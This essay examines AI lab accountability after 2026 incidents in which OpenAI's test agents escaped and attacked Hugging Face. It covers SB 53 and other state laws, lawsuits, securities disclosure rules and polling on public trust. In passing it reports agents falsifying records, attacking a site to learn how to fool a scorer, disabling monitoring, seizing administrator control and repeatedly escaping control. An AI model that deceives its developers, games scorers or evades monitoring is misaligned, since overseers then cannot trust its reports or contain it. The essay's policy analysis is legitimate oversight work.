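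The American fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU €600 million. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Federal law could also override the state laws, since SB 53 gives way to any conflicting federal law and the Trump administration wants a single federal standard.

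### Why a vague framework is safer for the lab

Suppose two labs each fail to monitor one agent in a hundred. A lab that promised in its framework to monitor every agent has broken California's law, while one that promised to monitor agents "as appropriate" has probably complied. The labs are equally careless, but only the one that made a checkable promise can be fined, so its lawyers will probably suggest switching to the vaguer wording next year.

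SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it requires a lab to describe its approach to each of the ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The Illinois audits won't solve the problem either, since the auditor will compare a lab's conduct with the lab's own framework. A decent argument for this design is that nobody knew in 2025 which thresholds were right, and a legislature that fixed them in law might have chosen badly and been slow to correct them.

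The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned this sort of wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman said was its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies' Seoul promises, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model.

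OpenAI also said that its tests had not shown such autonomy and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the framework ambiguous at all. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so this remains an allegation that OpenAI denies.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company announced it just when it needed it. Courts usually interpret unclear parts of an insurance policy in the customer's favour, because the insurer could have written them more clearly. Legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, so that vague wording would be interpreted against the lab that wrote it.

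Three months after the accusation, OpenAI put its legal commitments into the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which critics consider weaker. There is no evidence that the accusation prompted this, but under a law like SB 53, any lab is better off keeping its binding framework modest and making ambitious promises elsewhere. It cannot legally lie in those promises, but failing to keep them later would not violate its framework.

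### An attack that California did not need to hear about

Reporting the attack on Hugging Face may not have been mandatory, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four types in that definition require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack.

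The fourth type does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, such as mass casualties.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Sixteen days later, Greenblatt and the METR researchers described agents that falsified records and attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer. The condition about deception now looks much easier to meet, but the one about catastrophe is still doubtful, so Snow may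 well have been right.

The definition's more basic fault is that an official often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much danger the deception reveals, without the details a report would supply. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of any event likely to change the government's view of the risks, including security failures that hurt nobody. To limit the burden, they would let companies report less serious events periodically and in aggregate.

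Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the attack. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed.

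### The investigations, and what they have established

On August 3, fifteen Republican attorneys general made the first official demands in a letter to Altman, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks. They wrote that the company "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws. The letter was not a subpoena, but a court can punish a company that destroys records after such a warning. The demand to stop testing had a drawback, because labs use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is.

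California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more effect. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit named the company and the nonprofit foundation, whose restructuring Bonta had approved a year earlier. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI.

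These laws have advantages for the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. A judge can also order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based mostly on a count of individual brochures and other misleading messages about its pelvic mesh implants.

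OpenAI has admitted the attack and the missed warnings. Bonta also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight, that it misled the public about its safeguards, and that it obstructed his investigation. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, he further alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring it promised in its Preparedness Framework. No court has ruled on these allegations.

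A new claim is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The number alone doesn't prove deception. "Lost control" could describe an attack on another company or an agent that opened one forbidden web page, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these events. But the public learned the total only because an official with subpoena power asked for it.

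OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him calling OpenAI's response "extensive and transparent". He has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also admitted to break-ins, but none of them has described an attack by hundreds of agents after weeks of missed warnings.

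The suit could also make labs less candid. Bonta's evidence included OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Competitors that see a lab sued over its disclosures have reason to publish less, unless they expect a worse penalty for silence.

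Other cases against OpenAI concern different conduct. Eight states sued it on October 14 over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, many of them children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. That defence looks stronger for OpenAI's research model, which accounted for most of the agents, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

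### Would selling shares add a check?

Investors can sometimes punish a false safety claim when regulators don't. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have had public shareholders for years, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, now has them too, according to a WIXY headline. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was expected to file for a share sale within weeks.

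An American company that sells shares to the public must first file a document describing its business and its main risks. If that document contains a materially false statement, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, investors who lose money can sue. The company can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith, as it can under SB 53. Its directors can use that defense, but only if they investigated reasonably. Directors who might have to pay damages themselves have a good reason to ask the head of safety for an unedited account.

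A publicly traded company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the company's own research systems. A listed company would have had to consider whether the rule covered such an incident. The rule applies less clearly to an attack on someone else's systems.

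Investors' interests are also narrower than the public's. A danger to the public, however serious, may not be material if it is unlikely to affect profits. Vague wording also helps companies. After Russian hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued it for misleading investors. In 2024 a judge allowed claims about a detailed security statement on the company's website but dismissed those about its blog posts and press releases, which were too general for investors to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case the following year.

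Companies also protect themselves by listing what might go wrong, but that protection is weaker when a listed problem has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet because it had described a privacy failure in its filings as only a possibility after Google had found one. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A lab that had counted 80 losses of control would take a similar risk if it told investors only that its agents "could" escape.

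## How do incidents change public trust, and what restores it?

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, *AI labs have a trust problem* (Nolan, 2026) treated the attack as proof of that problem. Polls can't yet confirm that the incidents of 2026 made people trust the labs less, partly because pollsters and reporters often mix up worry about AI, trust in the companies that build it, and belief in a particular safety claim.

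People can hold these attitudes in any combination. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may still believe what a lab writes in a system card. Trusting the labs can even make people worry more, because Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both warned that AI could be very dangerous.

### What pollsters have asked

Most of the headline figures measure worry. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) took this to mean that people trust AI less the more they see of it. But the question wasn't about trust, and 71% in the same survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which could happen even if every lab were honest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, is more directly related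 to the summer's events. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison also measures worry. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In its September poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% thought so, a difference smaller than the March poll's margin of error. The figure had changed much more between April 2025 and March 2026, when it rose from 44% to 55%.

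Fewer polls measure trust in companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) each repeat a question from earlier years. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) includes the wording of Gallup's question. CNBC's poll of young adults, described in Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (2026), covered nine executives.

| Poll | Question | Date and sample | Result | Same question earlier |
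|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | February 17–23, 2026; 5,119 adults | 59% had little or none | 59% in August 2024 |
| Gallup and Bentley University | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | May 4–11, 2026; 3,270 adults | 27% said a lot or some | 31% in May 2025 |
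| CNBC and Generation Lab, in Wilkins | "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | Published in August 2026; over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 | 69% did not trust Sam Altman | None |
| Quinnipiac University | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Published September 30, 2026; US adults | 74% had little or none | None |

Pew and Gallup finished these interviews before July, and the two later polls have no earlier figures for comparison. In February, 33% of Americans had at least some confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33% had confidence in tech leaders in November. This doesn't show that trust held steady, because the questions were different. The November question was about tech leaders in general and whether they act in the public's interest.

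The CNBC results also suggest that such ratings follow events only loosely. More than three in four young adults distrusted Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Fewer distrusted Altman, although OpenAI's agents had done much more damage than Anthropic's. Many respondents may not have known who Amodei was. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults said they had heard of ChatGPT and 51% said they had heard of Claude. As a company, though, Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible companies in May, while OpenAI ranked 68th, according to Axios (2026).

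Trust was already falling before anyone outside the labs knew about the incidents. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* recorded a rise in trust from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but the figure had fallen to 27% by May 2026. Among people under 30, it had dropped from 30% to 20% in a year. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) dates the peak of trust in the AI industry to October 2025. If a poll found lower trust this autumn than last spring, the incidents might therefore be only part of the cause.

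Two existing surveys could help separate the causes. Laughlin's figures come from a daily tracker by the polling company Morning Consult, so its results for OpenAI might show a sudden drop after July 21. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses interviews with the same 1,241 people in spring and summer, which show whether individuals changed their minds. But the summer interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI took responsibility, and they covered AI's effects and regulation instead of trust in companies. Nobody appears to have published the comparison needed to separate the causes, so the effect of the incidents on public trust is still unmeasured.

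Even less is known about whether people believe particular safety claims. The closest poll question, in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, was "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Verasight asked it in June, and it measures whom people trust to judge safety rather than whether they believe a given claim. No pollster seems to have asked whether people believe, for example, OpenAI's estimate that its new monitor would have caught the July attack more than a day early.

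### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. They argued that this willingness depends on believing that the other party can do the job (ability), wants to do you good apart from any profit motive (benevolence), and keeps to principles you find acceptable (integrity).

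A failed sandbox mainly raises doubts about a company's ability, as do Anthropic's first search of its records, which missed one of its break-ins, and Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning. Softened promises, such as Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause and the exception for competitors that OpenAI added to its framework, raise doubts about integrity. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki raises similar doubts. A company raises doubts about its benevolence when it knowingly leaves other people to bear a risk. OpenAI executives would have done this if, as the New York Times reported, they called for faster testing after staff raised security concerns.

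Some failures are hard to classify without knowing what people were thinking. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue in June, they may have misjudged what they saw, which would be a failure of ability. If they realised that the agents might reach other companies' systems and carried on to save time, it was a failure of benevolence. OpenAI's own account supports misjudgment, but a company has good reason to present a failure as incompetence, because an apology then works better.

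### Apology, denial and silence

The best-known evidence for this comes from two experiments in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks. Students watched a video of an accountant's job interview, in which the interviewer brought up an accusation that the applicant had filed a tax return understating a client's income in a previous job. Some students heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that the applicant had broken them on purpose to please the client. The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

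Students trusted the applicant more after an apology if the accusation was about competence, but more after a denial if it was about integrity. The researchers attribute this to how people judge the two kinds of failure. A good accountant sometimes makes a mistake, so admitting one does little harm to trust and suggests that the person will learn from it. But people assume that an honest accountant never cheats, so a single confession of cheating convinces them that the accountant is dishonest.

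In the second experiment, the students also learned whether the applicant was guilty. An apology worked better than a denial if the evidence later showed guilt, and worse if it showed innocence. A denial is therefore risky for a company whose records a court may eventually read, such as OpenAI, which California has sued.

OpenAI's responses in 2026 roughly fit the approach that the first experiment supports. It described its technical mistakes at length and denied accusations about its motives, including the suggestion that it had fired three researchers for speaking out. The denials may be true, but a company with good public relations advice would respond the same way even if the accusations were true.

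A later paper by the same four researchers, *When More Blame Is Better Than Less* (2006), found that people who apologized for a failure of competence regained more trust by taking all the blame, while those who apologized for a failure of integrity regained more by also blaming outside pressure. By this reasoning, Anthropic probably helped itself in September when it shifted blame from a third party to its own models. The researchers' *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007) found that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation worked about as badly as a denial after a failure of competence, and about as badly as an apology after a failure of integrity. OpenAI would not say when it learned of the wiki posts or which policy the three researchers had broken. It may have good legal reasons, but the experiment suggests that many people will hold the silence against it.

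These studies are limited because the students judged a stranger from a short video and had no past record to consult. People who follow the labs can weigh a new apology against years of kept and broken promises.

### Losing trust and regaining it

Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) is the usual source for the idea that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only good news that made a big difference was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

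Slovic offered several reasons for the imbalance. An accident is a distinct event that makes the news, while safe operation gives reporters little to cover. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. And people who distrust an organisation avoid contact with it that might change their minds. The first reason applies strongly to AI labs, because an agent staying in its sandbox isn't news. The finding about the citizens' board suggests that giving an outside evaluator the power to stop a release might increase trust more than a long series of favourable reports. None of the evaluators now working inside Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have that power.

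In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated Slovic's exercise with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall. But people with firm opinions for or against the technology mostly interpreted the news to fit their views, and bad news most clearly outweighed good news among people in the middle. If AI is similar, the incidents may have changed few minds among the many Americans who already distrusted the companies. That might be one reason Quinnipiac's figure for worry hardly moved, although the poll can't show this.

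Trust can also recover. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a repeated game in which they could pass money to a partner and hope to get some back. The partner kept everything in the early rounds and then began to share, and players gradually trusted the partner again. If the partner had also lied about what it would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour. A promise to change sped up the recovery but made little difference to trust by the end.

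The game is much simpler than the relationship between a lab and the public, but it suggests that a lab could regain trust after an agent escapes by running its tests safely for a few years, while a false statement about the escape might damage its reputation for longer. So a lab drafting its first account of an incident has a selfish reason to leave out any claim it isn't sure of.

### Labels, endorsements and pauses

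Little research tests how people react to AI companies' own safety statements, and the closest experiments study certification labels. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski, Michaela Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially for high-stakes decisions. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy more than their worries about how well the system worked.

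A label can raise trust whether or not the product deserves it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The certifier had set low standards, and the sites that most needed to look respectable had the most reason to apply. Labs promised under the White House accord to hire auditors. If those auditors set easy tests, the label "independently audited" could mislead the public in the same way.

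In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, 44% of respondents said safety guardrails would raise their trust, while endorsement by brands they trust came last at 13%. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked 1,000 adults about pausing AI development to evaluate each model more carefully. About half (51%) said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18% said it would do so a lot. Among those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% said this was because they would still distrust AI.

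People are often poor at predicting their own reactions, and Just Capital's sample came from an online panel that was not randomly selected. But the survey was unusually well timed, because it took place on August 18, the day OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Surveying the same people again in September would have shown whether a real pause raised their trust, at least among those who had heard of it.

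An inexpensive experiment could test whether an auditor's independence affects public trust. Researchers would show one group OpenAI's claim about its monitor, a second group the same claim with a statement that METR had checked it, and a third group the same claim with a statement that METR had checked it but OpenAI could edit METR's report. If the second and third groups responded in the same way, a lab could gain the public's trust as easily with a weak audit as with a strong one.

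### Trust in the right places

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, rather than simply to trust more. She therefore thinks that how to restore trust is the wrong question. To judge whom to trust, people need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the particular matter at hand. You might sensibly trust a teacher to teach your child to read but not to drive the school bus.

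Suppose one lab keeps nine promises in ten and another keeps five, and the public expects each to keep seven. An advertising campaign then raises both expectations to eight. Average trust has gone up, but people now overestimate the worse lab by three promises in ten instead of two. A scandal that lowered trust in the worse lab to five would reduce average trust but leave people better informed.

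On this view, the finding that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies isn't good or bad news by itself, since the public may be right. The survey question is also too broad to be much use, because a lab can deserve trust when it reports a model's coding scores but not when it describes its willingness to delay a launch.

O'Neill is also sceptical about transparency, arguing that publishing more information can bury people in material they can't assess and does little to stop deliberate deception. OpenAI and the outside reviewers each published a long report on the Hugging Face attack, and very few people will read both. She thinks it helps when people with enough time, experience and independence examine an institution's work and explain their judgment in a form that others can question.

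A reader who can't assess OpenAI's logs must then decide whether to trust METR, which depends on the labs for access. But that question is easier to answer, since anyone can ask who chose an evaluator and who could edit its report. O'Neill's argument is also little help when nobody can give good evidence. A sensible reader would then withhold belief without assuming that the lab is lying.

### Does criticism teach labs to say less?

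OpenAI's August reports disclosed much more than the law seems to have required. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), much of the coverage then focused on what the reports omitted. Commentators asked why OpenAI had not stopped the test after discovering the message board and why it had given the outside reviewers only six days on site. Earlier that month, just after OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, Forlini had written in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) that the crisis was costing OpenAI millions. Executives at a competitor who saw this reaction might conclude that publishing two vague paragraphs is safer.

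Whether a lab gains by keeping quiet about an incident depends on how likely exposure is and how much more it would cost than admission. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a lab $30 million in lost business, while exposure by a journalist costs $100 million. Silence is then cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is below 30%. If the public reacted equally badly in both cases, silence would be cheaper on average unless exposure was certain. Critics can therefore encourage candour by going easier on companies that come forward, or by searching harder for hidden incidents, as the researchers who found the wiki posts did.

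Some evidence suggests that the public already makes this distinction. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in *Stealing Thunder* (2005) that people considered a company more credible if it revealed a crisis itself than if someone else revealed it first. In 2026, Hugging Face (in July) and outside researchers (in September) each revealed an OpenAI incident before OpenAI did, while Anthropic announced its own break-ins.

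Other industries have written the distinction into their rules. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator may still record the violation. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Through these reports, airlines and regulators learn about many near misses that no inspector would have seen.

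Hospitals offer evidence about what happens when organisations admit serious harm. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits after the programme started. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. But disclosing errors didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that many lawyers had expected.

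Such a rule would separate an AI lab's responsibility for an incident from its credit for disclosing it. Anthropic would deserve some leniency for disclosing its fourth break-in before anyone else exposed it, but would remain responsible for the break-in. OpenAI would earn partial credit for its late but voluntary admission of the missed warnings, and almost none for confirming the wiki episode after Reuters had reported it.
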